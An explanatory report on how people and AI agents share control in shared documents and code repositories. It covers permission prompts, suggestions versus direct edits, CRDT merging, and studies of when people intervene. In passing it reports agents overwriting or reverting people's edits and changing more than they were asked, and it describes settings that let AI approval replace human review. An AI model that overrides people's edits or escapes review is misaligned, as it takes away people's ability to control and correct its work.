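# People and AI agents working together in code review and document editing: who keeps control

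## What does it mean for a person and an agent to share a workspace?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing a file or running a command, rather than only answering in text. A shared workspace is a document, canvas or code repository (a software project's files and their history) that both a person and an agent can see and change. Word processors and code-hosting sites now include such agents. In both writing and programming, someone eventually accepts or rejects a change, and products differ a good deal in who decides.

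Suppose an analyst is finishing a report in Google Docs, and a colleague has left critical comments on the introduction. The analyst asks Gemini, Google's AI model, to rewrite the introduction in response. Gemini reads the comments and drafts new wording, a feature Google (2026) announced in July. The analyst reviews the draft before it goes into the report. A suggestion, called a tracked change in Microsoft Word, is a proposed edit that changes the text only when someone accepts it. Google Docs normally shows a suggestion's new words in a different colour and its deleted words crossed out. The document's owner can accept suggestions one by one or, according to Google's help page, all at once with one button.

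Suppose a developer assigns a bug report to Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent on the code-hosting site GitHub. (Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub use the name Copilot for several AI products.) The agent creates a branch, a separate line of work where it can edit files without touching the main code. It makes its edits, runs tests and opens a pull request, which is a request to add its changes to the project. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a pull request's page as containing the discussion, the results of automated checks and a diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes. In code review, someone other than the author reads the diff and comments on it. The developer can ask the agent for changes in a comment or push corrections to the branch directly. When the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the pull request, which adds its changes to the project's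 main code.

The analyst can order a rewrite and approve it alone, but the developer often cannot. If the repository requires approvals, GitHub in effect treats the person who asked for the work as one of its authors. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer has to approve.

### Hand-off, turn-taking and concurrent work

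The developer in this example works by hand-off, giving the agent a task and looking at the result only when the agent has finished. In turn-taking, the agent drafts a paragraph or changes a function, then waits for the person's reply before continuing. In concurrent work, both act in the same workspace at the same time.

Concurrent work requires more of the software. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, gave ten professional designers an agent that built web pages in the design program Figma while they watched. The designers could see where the agent was going wrong and wanted to step in. But this first version of the agent tracked the state of the canvas as a whole and did not separate the designer's changes from its own, so it sometimes reverted what the designer had just done. Designers who ran into this stopped intervening, even though they still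 had permission to edit.

One product can support all three ways of working, and a person may switch among them within an hour. The choice affects how much control the person has, because in a hand-off they can shape the work only at the start and the end, while in concurrent work they can also shape it in between.

### Four powers

"Control" in such a workspace covers several powers, and an interface can give each of them to the person, to the agent or to both:

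- to propose a change without making it;
- to edit the document or code itself;
- to run an action with effects outside the text, such as executing a command;
- to accept a change into the version that other people rely on.

The table shows how four arrangements distribute these powers. The first is a research prototype described in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025). Its agents reply in comments and never edit the text, a restriction meant to keep users in control. The other three are commercial products, and their entries follow the makers' own documentation: Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, GitHub's *Application card* for its agents (which covers the command-line tool Copilot CLI), and GitHub's page on the risks of the cloud agent.

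| Arrangement | Propose | Edit | Run an action | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment-only writing agent (Lehmann and colleagues' prototype) | Person and agent | Person only | Agent can only post comments; a person starts its tasks or sets a trigger for them | Person, by working a comment into the text |
| Directly editing agent (Copilot in Word) | Person and agent | Person and agent | Agent can draw on the user's files and email, but not on external tools | Often no separate step: the edit is already in the text, and the person can undo it |
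| Coding agent that asks first (Copilot CLI) | Person and agent | Person; agent after permission | Person; agent after permission | Person, one action at a time |
| Coding agent that opens pull requests (Copilot cloud agent) | Person and agent | Person; agent on a single branch | Agent runs tests in a temporary environment; the project's own automated workflows wait for a person | Person reviews and merges |

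Word is the hardest of the four to place. Copilot usually changes the document directly. But when it uses Work IQ (Microsoft's system for drawing on a user's files, emails and meetings) in a shared document, it first shows a preview in the chat and waits for the user to confirm, to keep private material out of text that colleagues can read. If Track Changes is on, Copilot's edits appear as tracked changes, which a person must accept or reject because Copilot cannot. Since April 2026, the user can also ask Copilot to turn tracking on, as Hendrich (2026) announced for Microsoft in *Copilot in Word*.

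Settings can also shift control from people to agents. Copilot CLI relies on permission prompts, which require a person to allow an action before the agent takes it, but some coding agents have modes in which a second AI model makes most of these decisions. For the cloud agent, a person must by default approve a run of the project's automated workflows, because these may have access to passwords and other secrets. Waiting for approval slows the work, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a way for administrators to remove this requirement.

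Accepting changes is no longer left entirely to people. The cloud agent cannot approve or merge a pull request, but Copilot code review is an AI reviewer, an agent that comments on, approves or blocks pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced a setting that lets its approval count toward the number a repository requires. The setting is off by default. Administrators who turn it on can limit it to certain file paths, and a new change to the code cancels the approval, as it would a human reviewer's. The announcement contains no exception for pull requests opened by another Copilot agent. If a repository requires only one approval, the only step left to a person might therefore be merging the pull request.

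### Where a person can exercise control

Before the agent starts, the person writes the task and, in some tools, corrects a plan. Limits on the agent are also set at this stage. On GitHub, only people with write access to a repository can start the cloud agent, and the agent can push to only one branch, regardless of what the person asks for.

While the agent works, the person can watch, give new instructions, stop it, or edit alongside it. Son and colleagues built a second version of their design agent that allowed all of these. Copilot in Word displays progress messages during longer edits. An agent can also ask for permission and wait for an answer, whereas a person who is only watching has to notice a problem and act in time.

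The person reads the suggestion or the diff and decides whether to accept it. Afterwards, they can still undo an edit, restore an earlier version of a document, or revert (undo) a merged code change.

The last stage, undoing a change, can restore almost any text, but only if someone notices that something is wrong, and a direct edit can do damage in places nobody was looking. Microsoft warns that when Copilot rewrites a paragraph in Word, a comment attached to the paragraph may disappear, so a colleague's objection could be lost along with the sentence it was about. Actions are harder to undo than edits. Reverting a code change, for example, does not make a password secret again once a workflow has leaked it. This is the main reason to treat running an action as a separate power from editing, and to ask for permission in advance when its effects reach outside the workspace.

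### When to act, and what to show

Long before language models, researchers studied when software should act and when it should ask. They called this area mixed-initiative interaction, meaning that either the person or the software may take the next step. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate and the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

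Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does not, and the user wanted the action or did not. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *b* be what a wanted action gains compared with doing nothing, and *c* what an unwanted action loses compared with doing nothing. Acting has the higher expected value when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is to say when

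$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act whenever *p* is above 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold rises to 90%. Opening the wrong week in a calendar does almost no harm, but deleting the wrong file may do a lot, so the same agent can reasonably open the calendar unasked and stop before deleting a file. Horvitz counted the bother of a needless question as a harm too. He also wanted users to be able to start and stop the service easily and to refine its results, which covers most of the points of control above.

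LookOut's task was easy by present standards because it offered only one service, and its designers could train it on about 1,000 messages labeled relevant or irrelevant. Wang and Lu, in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, object that mixed-initiative models treat the structure of a task as fixed or leave it implicit, whereas in real projects people work out what the problem is as they go. An agent halfway through a long coding task may therefore be relying on an estimate of the user's goals that was good an hour ago but is now out of date.

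The other older idea is workspace awareness, which Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, define as an up-to-the-moment understanding of how another person is interacting with the shared workspace. They break it into questions. Who is here, and who made that change? What are they doing, to which object, and with what goal? Where are they working, what can they see, and what can they reach? People around a table get most of the answers without extra effort, by watching one another's hands, noticing objects change and overhearing remarks. Software for remote work removes many of these cues, so designers have to restore some of them.

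Gutwin and Greenberg's theory was about groups of two to five people, but it also applies quite well to agents. An agent has no hands to watch, so Son and colleagues gave theirs a character that moved across the canvas to the part it was working on. GitHub shows authorship by recording Copilot as the author of its changes and the developer who requested them as co-author. Reach, meaning which parts of the workspace someone can change, may be the element that matters most with agents. Gutwin and Greenberg observe that people can sometimes change parts of a workspace that they cannot see. An agent creates the opposite problem for the person, because it can change files that the person does not have open.

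### The two jobs of code review

The diff answers some of these questions after the fact, if someone reads it. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied why people review code at Microsoft, where Bird worked, and what their comments are about. They observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by content. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed out small logic errors. Comments on making code tidier or more readable made up 29%, and the next largest group was questions and answers about the purpose of the change.

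The other job of review is to spread understanding of the code. Reviewers learn how a part of the system works, authors learn the team's conventions, and nobody can change code that others depend on without the team noticing. Few programmers ranked this first (8% chose knowledge transfer and 9% team awareness), though all but one of the interviewees brought up learning without being asked. The two jobs also depend on each other. Programmers said that, of all the purposes of review, finding defects requires the most understanding of a change, and 82% reported that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper. A team that stops learning its own code should therefore expect to get worse at finding defects in it.

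Agents may already be weakening code review's role in helping people understand the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were about understanding, compared with 17% on agent-written code. Reviewers may be engaging less with an agent's work, or they may simply see little point in asking a program why it did something. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) predicts that this role will weaken further, because reviewers have less reason to read the code when an agent gives them a finished risk report and a chatbot answers their questions.

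*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues, by contrast, that agents can serve every goal of review with fewer resources. It claims that the explanations and summaries an agent writes at the time of the merge spread knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's passing remarks. Agents can almost certainly provide these explanations, but the team learns nothing from them if nobody reads them, whereas review requires at least one person to look at the change.

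But the same paper argues that agents write code faster than people can review it, so the queue grows and time pressure turns human review into a formality. The worry is plausible, since earlier research, summarised in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), had already found that review is mentally demanding and limited by attention. The interface still lets a reviewer in that position refuse a change, but the reviewer no longer pays attention when deciding. The project's history doesn't reveal this, because an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the change. Product documentation can establish who is able to refuse a change, but finding out whether people look before they accept requires measuring how long they spend on a diff, how often they turn a request down, and whether they catch a deliberately planted fault.

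## How can an agent edit a document while people are typing in it?

An agent can override a person's decision by overwriting what they have just typed, without anyone accepting the change. Preventing this is a technical problem, and most of the solution is older than AI agents. In a live editor, each person's computer keeps its own copy of the document so that typing feels instant, and the computers exchange changes over the network. The changes arrive late and in different orders, but every copy has to end up with the same text.

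### How the copies stay in agreement

Suppose a project plan says "The survey will start in May and will run for a period of six weeks." One person changes "May" to "June". Meanwhile, a colleague has asked an agent to tighten the paragraph, and the agent's version reads "The survey starts in May and runs for six weeks."

If the editor described each change by its position, the person's edit would go out as an instruction to replace characters 26 to 28 with "June". On a copy that already has the agent's shorter wording, those characters spell "and", so that copy would read "The survey starts in May June runs for six weeks", while the person's own screen would show different text. *A simple approach to building a real-time collaborative text editor* (2017) works through the same failure with two people, one of whom has a slow connection.

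Google Docs uses operational transformation, which recalculates the position of each incoming edit to account for edits made in the meantime. Many newer editors use a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure whose copies can change separately and still merge into the same result. In a text CRDT, every character gets a permanent ID when someone types it, such as the number of the author's device plus a running count. An edit then takes the form "delete these three characters and insert four new ones after this space", and the IDs stay the same even when the surrounding text moves. A deleted character disappears from the screen, but the software usually keeps its ID so that edits arriving late can still refer to it.

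Each copy applies edits as they arrive. If two people insert text at the same point, a fixed rule based on their identities puts the insertions in the same order in every copy. The order in which edits arrive doesn't change the final text, and neither does receiving an edit twice. *AgentRoom* (2026), which describes a live workspace for several coding agents, states that any two copies that have received the same set of edits are therefore identical, a guarantee known as strong eventual consistency.

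Everyone's copy of a document can match and still contain nonsense. If two people replace "May" with "June" at the same moment, both insertions survive and everyone sees "JuneJune". Kleppmann, Gomes and colleagues showed in *Interleaving anomalies in collaborative text editors* (2019) that several published algorithms could even mix the characters of two such insertions, which here might give "JuJunene".

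### What happens to "June"

Suppose a person changes "May" to "June" after the agent has read the paragraph. The agent's version still says "May", so if its software replaces the whole text, the person's change is lost and nobody gets a warning.

If the person's edit hasn't yet reached the agent's copy when the agent makes the replacement, the agent's software deletes only the characters in that copy, which don't include the four letters of "June". Those letters survive and end up next to whatever text remains nearby, so the paragraph might end "runs for six weeks.June". The developers of Sim, a product whose files several people can edit at once, wrote a test in which an agent's rewrite deleted a paragraph that someone was editing. They expected the person's edit to vanish, but Yjs, the widely used CRDT library they had built on, kept the text and moved it.

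Small edits work much better. The agent's software can delete "a period of" and both uses of "will", then add an "s" to "start" and "run". None of these edits changes the month, and the merged sentence reads "The survey starts in June and runs for six weeks."

If the agent leaves a suggestion, "June" appears in the document as soon as the person types it, and the agent's wording stays beside it for review. Accepting a suggestion that marks individual words gives the same sentence as the small edits. Accepting one that replaces the whole sentence could bring "May" back, although the person has a chance to notice this first.

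Even small edits can combine badly. Suppose the colleague had also asked the agent to say when the survey ends. The agent assumes a May start and adds "until mid-June", so the merged text becomes "The survey starts in June and runs for six weeks, until mid-June." The merge keeps every character that either of them added, but the end date is wrong. A CRDT can't detect the error because it tracks characters and has no record that the end date depends on the start date.

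*CodeCRDT* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often this happens when several agents write code together in one live document. Nobody had to resolve a merge by hand in any of the 600 runs. But the researchers inspected 60 of the runs and put the rate of conflicts in meaning, such as duplicate declarations and broken references, at about 5–10%. They also report rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which cannot average out to 5–10%, so the true rate is unclear. Their system used the programming language's own error checks to look for these conflicts. Prose has no equivalent checks, so someone has to read the text to find such conflicts.

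### Why agents overwrite text

People mostly type a few characters at a time while looking at the surrounding text, whereas a language model takes seconds or minutes to generate a whole passage. *CRDTs are not enough when your coworker is an agent*, a 2026 post on the forum Hacker News by developers of a shared editor, points out that the agent works from a snapshot taken before it began generating and has no built-in awareness of who else is active in the document. The easiest approach to program is to replace the old passage with the new one. Sim's first version did this each time more text arrived from the model, which erased whatever a colleague had just typed. The first version of the agent in Macro's *Agents Attacking Documents with CRDTs* replaced whole blocks of the document.

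One fix is to compare the agent's new text with the document and send only the differences, but the result depends on which version of the document the software uses. In the survey example, if the software uses the live document, it finds that the person's "June" differs from the agent's text and changes it back to "May". Sim's developers avoided this by giving the agent a private copy, made when the agent starts writing. The software compares each new piece of text with that copy alone, so the differences contain only what the agent changed. The private copy and the agent's rewrite both say "May", so the software sends no edit to the month and the person's "June" stays.

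The agent can also work through narrower tools. Willis (2026), in *AI agents as CRDT peers*, describes a demonstration editor in which the agent searches for a phrase, places its cursor at the match and inserts text there. The editor ties the match to the identities of the characters, so it remains valid when someone adds a paragraph above. The framework in Agent-Native's *Real-Time Collaboration* gives its agent a find-and-replace command that changes only the words it finds. If a person has already altered those words, the search presumably fails, which is much better than overwriting the person's changes.

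### The agent as an editing peer

In these designs the agent joins the document as a peer, and its changes take the same form as a person's. Willis's agent, Electra, has a coloured cursor that moves through the text as it writes, and a status label shows whether it is thinking, composing or idle. The editor also sends Electra the position of the user's cursor and any selected text, so that "rewrite this paragraph" refers to the right paragraph. These features give both the user and the agent much of the workspace awareness that Gutwin and Greenberg described. Willis's employer, Electric, sells hosting for the underlying system, and the post describes how the editor works but reports no user tests.

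If the agent's edits went into the user's undo history, pressing undo would step back through the generated text piece by piece. Sim labels the agent's edits so that a person's undo command skips them and reverses only that person's own typing. But this means undo can't remove a bad paragraph the agent wrote, so someone has to delete it or restore an earlier version.

An agent that edits as a peer and writes quickly can still leave people with little control while it works. Sim locks the document for the person who started the agent until it finishes, so that the two don't fight over the cursor. Everyone else can keep typing, but the person who best knows what the agent was supposed to do can't correct its text as it writes. Electra runs on a server and keeps working after the user closes the laptop, though a user who stays to watch can cancel a rewrite halfway through.

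A CRDT also doesn't determine whether the agent should write in a section where someone else is working, which was the main complaint in the Hacker News post. Builders have to add that judgment themselves. Son and colleagues' second design agent, for instance, could distinguish the user's changes from its own. Lehmann and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting their agents to comments.

### Why coding agents meet conflicts later

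A coding agent usually works on its own branch or in a separate copy of the files, so nobody types into the text it is changing. When the agent's work is merged with other people's, Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built around, compares both versions with the last one they had in common. If only one side has changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both have changed the same line, Git reports a conflict and leaves both versions of the line in the file for someone to resolve.

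If the survey sentence were a line in a code repository, Git would stop the merge and show the person's line with "June" next to the agent's shorter line with "May". A live editor that received small edits would have combined them without telling anyone. Git's interruption would be unnecessary here, since the combined sentence was fine, but Git has a person decide whenever two changes touch the same line.

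Git offers no such protection when the changes are in different places. A developer might rename a function in one file while the agent writes a call to the old name in another, and Git would merge both without reporting a conflict. Automated tests would probably catch the mistake. Developers also lose the benefit of a branch if they edit files in the same folder where an agent is running, because either one can overwrite the other's work.

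Branches have not caught on for ordinary documents, perhaps because they take some learning. In *Single-Player Mode*, Koh describes writing a strategy paper with a partner at an investment firm in early 2026. Koh used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which saved the paper as a file on Koh's computer. The most common connector between outside agents and Google Docs could read a document but not write to it, so Koh pasted each draft into Google Docs for the partner to edit and then worked the partner's changes into the local file. A shared Git repository would have made the pasting unnecessary, but both would have had to learn to use branches and commits (saved snapshots). Koh still wants the part of that routine that lets people reverse anything an agent has done.

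### What Word, Google Docs and Notion allow

The main document editors have built-in agents with different defaults. The table shows what each agent can do as of late 2026, according to the makers' documentation. Notion is a program in which teams keep shared pages and databases.

| Editor and agent | Direct edits | Suggestions | Comments | Ways to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word (Copilot) | Yes, by default | When Track Changes is on | Writes, answers and manages them | Undo, earlier versions |
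| Google Docs (Gemini) | When drafting with "Help me create" | Yes, for changes to existing text | Drafts them for the user to post | Version history |
| Notion (Notion Agent) | Yes, by default | When the user asks for them | Reads them but cannot write them | Page history |

Microsoft (2026) announced in February that Copilot's ordinary chat in Word would be able to edit the document directly, and that users could turn this off. Microsoft's help page lists comments among the things Copilot cannot add or modify, but Microsoft (2026) added the ability to write and answer them in a June notice.

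Google's *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs* describes a more cautious approach, in which Gemini's changes to existing text appear as suggestions. These stay private until the user approves them, so colleagues don't see the new wording before then, according to techyes' *Google workspace gemini ai docs sheets drive*, a press report on the spring 2026 release. In the trial version that Google documents, Gemini can also draft a comment or reply, which the user clicks to post.

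"Help me create" is the exception because it writes straight into the document, where colleagues with edit access can watch the text arrive. When Google documented the feature in 2025, the version history credited this text to the account's owner and not to Gemini, so anyone checking it later would conclude that a person had written the text.

Notion's agent has the same access to pages as the person using it, and at first it could only edit them directly. In August, Notion's *Ask your agent to suggest edits* (2026) introduced the option of having the agent propose changes, which the user approves one by one. Notion recommends this for line-by-line work such as correcting grammar. For bigger jobs, Notion's *What’s New* describes a Plan Mode, in which the agent asks questions and sets out a plan before it acts. The person can correct the agent's aim at that stage but can't review the wording,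 which hasn't been written yet. The agent treats email differently from pages and, according to Notion, asks the user to confirm before it sends a message.

When an agent makes suggestions or comments, a person decides whether to accept the changes. The same is true when it works on a branch, as long as a person does the merging. A direct edit takes effect without that approval. Google Docs lets the person decide on ordinary edits by default. In Word and Notion, someone first has to turn on Track Changes or ask for suggestions, which a busy user may well forget to do.

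Tracked changes also pile up, and Microsoft offers Copilot to help with them. In one of the sample prompts Hendrich published, the user asks Copilot to go through all the unresolved changes and comments and write a short summary at the top of the document. If Copilot made the changes, the person may accept them based on Copilot's own description.

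## When do people step in while an agent is working?

In a hand-off, an agent may misread the task and work for half an hour before anyone looks. To step in earlier, the person has to be watching, notice the problem and expect the agent to respond sensibly. Researchers have studied this most closely in design software, where they could log what each person did while the agent ran. The evidence for documents and code comes from small experiments, interviews, a survey and two large sets of logs.

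### Ten designers who stopped intervening

Son and colleagues ran their first study with an agent that worked in Figma using 38 small operations, such as creating a rectangle or adding a shadow. The ten designers spoke their requests aloud and clicked on an object to show which one they meant. They had 15 minutes to make one section of a web page and 25 minutes to make a whole page. Each operation appeared on the canvas as the agent carried it out, and all ten could tell what the agent would do next. Five noticed that the agent had misread the task. Four realised from watching it that their instructions had been unclear. One saw the direction the top of the page was taking and went to collect reference images for the section below.

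Eight of the designers said that watching the agent made them more aware of how they wanted things done, and they wanted to join in. But those whose edits the agent reverted or misread held back and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards. Six of the ten were also wary because of other agents they had used, and feared that a change halfway through would derail the work.

### How CLEO tells a designer's edits from its own

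In the second version of the agent, called CLEO, the researchers replaced one part of the working cycle with three modules, each a set of instructions to a language model.

The change-detection module compares the canvas as the agent left it with the canvas as it is now. The agent was idle in between, so the designer must have made any changes.

The attribution module handles the harder case, in which the designer and the agent are both working. It compares the expected results of the operations the agent has just carried out with the actual canvas. If the agent placed a button at the left edge and the button is now in the middle, the designer must have moved it. The module receives a page summary that gives full details only for top-level elements, so it can more easily miss a change to a deeply nested one.

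The plan-update module then rewrites the agent's plan only if the designer has given a new instruction or made a change that contradicts the plan's general direction, so moving one button shouldn't cause the agent to redesign the page. The agent also has instructions not to delete or revert the designer's edits unless the designer asks, and to skip any part of the plan the designer has already done.

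### What twelve designers did

Twelve professional designers used CLEO to fill an empty section of a portfolio site and to design a start-up's web page from scratch. In a later session, they watched recordings of themselves and explained what they had done and why. The researchers divided the logs into 255 turns, each consisting of everything the agent did in response to one request.

The designers stepped in during 115 turns (45.1%), which is nearly two thirds of the turns in which they watched the agent at all. They worked at the same time as the agent in 33.7% of turns, gave it instructions in 26.7% and stopped it in 7.1%. They watched at some point in 70.2% of turns and never looked in the other 29.8%. At some point in 69.4% of turns, they left the agent alone and did something else. The activities overlap because designers changed what they were doing within a turn. In 101 turns (39.6%)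 they both watched and left the agent alone, so a hand-off often lasted for only part of the agent's run.

While the agent was running, some designers edited the element it was working on, or changed one item to show what they wanted done to the rest. Others completed a subtask the agent hadn't reached yet. A designer might also copy an unfinished piece and develop the copy separately while the agent continued the original.

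These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the designers were being recorded and had only one project to work on and no email to answer. Nobody did the same tasks without the new modules, so it isn't clear how much of the concurrent work was due to the modules.

### Why they stepped in

Watching came before every intervention. The researchers identified six triggers, meaning things that made a designer stop watching and act.

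| Trigger | Share of turns | What designers did |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's work fell below an acceptable standard | 15.29% | Edited alongside it, instructed it or stopped it |
| The designer thought of a new task for the agent | 15.29% | Instructed it or stopped it |
| The designer wanted to see or use a result sooner | 14.51% | Worked alongside it |
| The agent had read the task in a valid but unintended way | 10.59% | Edited alongside it, instructed it or stopped it |
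| The work was ready for fine detail | 9.80% | Worked alongside it |
| The unfinished work gave the designer an idea | 4.31% | Worked alongside it |

Of these reasons for stepping in, only two are problems with the agent's performance: doing poor work and interpreting the task in a way the person didn't intend. Better agents should make both less common, but their half-finished work will still give designers ideas. Son and colleagues therefore expect concurrent work to stay useful as agents improve. Their argument is good for work in which people find out what they want by seeing it, but weaker for routine bug fixes.

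The same trigger could lead one designer to edit the page and another to press stop. Son and colleagues attribute this difference to four "enabling factors". One was whether designers knew what the agent could do. Designers who didn't know tended to watch until the end, even after seeing something go wrong, to find out how well it would manage. Another was how important their own work seemed compared with the agent's. Designers who needed full concentration left the agent alone, those with work of similar importance gave it an instruction, and those with nothing else to do edited alongside it.

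Designers also made changes themselves when that was easier than describing them. For example, they adjusted spacing by hand because it is tedious to put into words. Finally, they stopped the agent when they thought it couldn't do the task at all.

Four of the twelve people sometimes let a problem go because they were busy and correcting the agent felt like too much trouble. So neither an agent nor a researcher reading its logs can assume that people approve of the work just because they didn't step in.

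People who browse the web with an agent step in for similar reasons. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks, half of which the participants chose themselves. The participants corrected errors, took over on pages that were too complicated for the agent, and added preferences they had left out. For instance, someone who asks an agent to buy toothpaste may not think to mention their preferred brand until the agent chooses a different one.

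The participants differed in whether they gave control back. Some stepped in early and briefly and then let the agent continue, while others kept alternating with it. Others waited until late in the task and finished it themselves, and some hardly intervened at all. The grouping is rough because the researchers set their algorithm to find four groups among only 20 people. Still, the late takeovers show how counting interventions can mislead, because a person who takes over for good has stopped working with the agent.

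### What carries over to text and code

Son and colleagues suggest that, in writing, people could use draft paragraphs as they use unfinished elements on a canvas, revising them or copying them into a separate version. In programming, a person might refine a function or a test while the agent works elsewhere.

Attribution is the easiest part of CLEO to carry over, and Sim's private copy already separates the agent's changes from everyone else's in a text document. But separating the changes doesn't make the agent reconsider its own, as the wrong end date in the survey example showed. With something like CLEO's plan-update module, the agent would at least have received the new month before calculating that date.

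Watching works less well for text and code than for visual design. A designer can see at a glance that a button is too big, but a paragraph has to be read, and a half-written function may not run yet. Coding agents usually show a trace, a running record of their commands, edits and remarks. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents for code, research, images or video. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the traces illegible, and eleven said they switched to other work while they waited. One regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

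Pu and colleagues then built a side panel called Sidecar, which lists decisions the agent has made without asking and lets the person try out ideas without affecting the run. Most of the team works for Google, which sells such agents. Sixteen people worked both with and without Sidecar. With it, they spent less time away from the task and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but also reported a higher mental workload.

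Programmers who do notice a mistake have few good ways to correct it. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. Most reviewed a run only after it had ended, though some watched the intermediate steps if a task was ambiguous or risky. When the agent went wrong, letting it continue could spread the error, and restarting it threw away good work. The researchers' tool, VibeTrace, lets a person return to the step where the error began and have the agent continue from there with a correction.

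The agent also has to make good use of the correction. In its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, lists an evaluation of how well its model handles interruptions and feedback during a run.

### Who stops the work more often?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes usage logs from Claude Code, which Anthropic sells. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without any manual approval of its actions, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

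Claude also sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the agent's own stops in 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
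| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, according to Anthropic, which trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

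An independent data set shows the opposite order, with users interrupting the agent more often than it stopped to ask. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask in 3.0–3.2% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent had written.

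The two studies may be counting different things. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification is a call to the tool Claude Code uses to present a question with a set of options. If they counted only those calls, they missed questions the agent asked in ordinary text at the end of a turn, which Anthropic's count appears to include. Developers who publish their logs may also differ from Claude Code's users as a whole. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of logs, it is safer not to say whether the person or the agent stops the work more often.

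Most correction in SWE-chat happened after the agent had finished a turn. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, for instance by reporting that something was still broken or asking for a different approach. (The figure is approximate because a language model did the labelling.) The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and 90% of turns took less than 90 seconds. Turns this short give people little reason to interrupt. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions with AI in code editors, describes a similar pattern, in which people first set out the task and then mostly react to the AI's output and to failures.

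In SWE-chat, users often interrupted Claude Code when it presented a finished plan and asked to leave its planning mode. This action made up 0.1% of all agent actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Users seem to read the plan and redirect the agent before it changes any code. A plan is short and arrives at a natural pause, so it is much easier to check than a trace that is still scrolling.

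### Are experienced users still watching?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions to mean that new users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Many experienced users may instead have stopped paying attention.

If they had all stopped watching, interruptions should have fallen sharply, and instead they nearly doubled. That makes complete abdication very unlikely. Partial abdication is harder to rule out, because Anthropic reports auto-approval and interruptions as separate averages. Suppose experienced users auto-approve 40% of their sessions, barely look at those and interrupt 2% of the turns in them. Suppose they follow the other 60% closely and interrupt 14% of turns. If both kinds of session have equally many turns, the overall rate is

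$$0.4 \times 2\% + 0.6 \times 14\% = 9.2\%$$

which is about what Anthropic found. In this invented case, people would hardly be watching in the very sessions where the agent had the most freedom. The published averages would look the same if users interrupted 9% of turns in both kinds of session, which would fit Anthropic's reading much better.

Interruptions can also rise without anyone paying closer attention. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the permission prompt, but a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent to object. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Some interruptions require no monitoring, such as when someone comes back from lunch, finds the agent hanging and stops it. Slowness, hanging and excess account for 17% of the reasons for interrupting.

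The most experienced users in the data are also unusually active. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These users may have worked differently from the typical newcomer from the start.

A falling intervention rate would be just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, but Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the staff may have had less to correct.

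For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only about a third stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command or modify a file it should have left alone.

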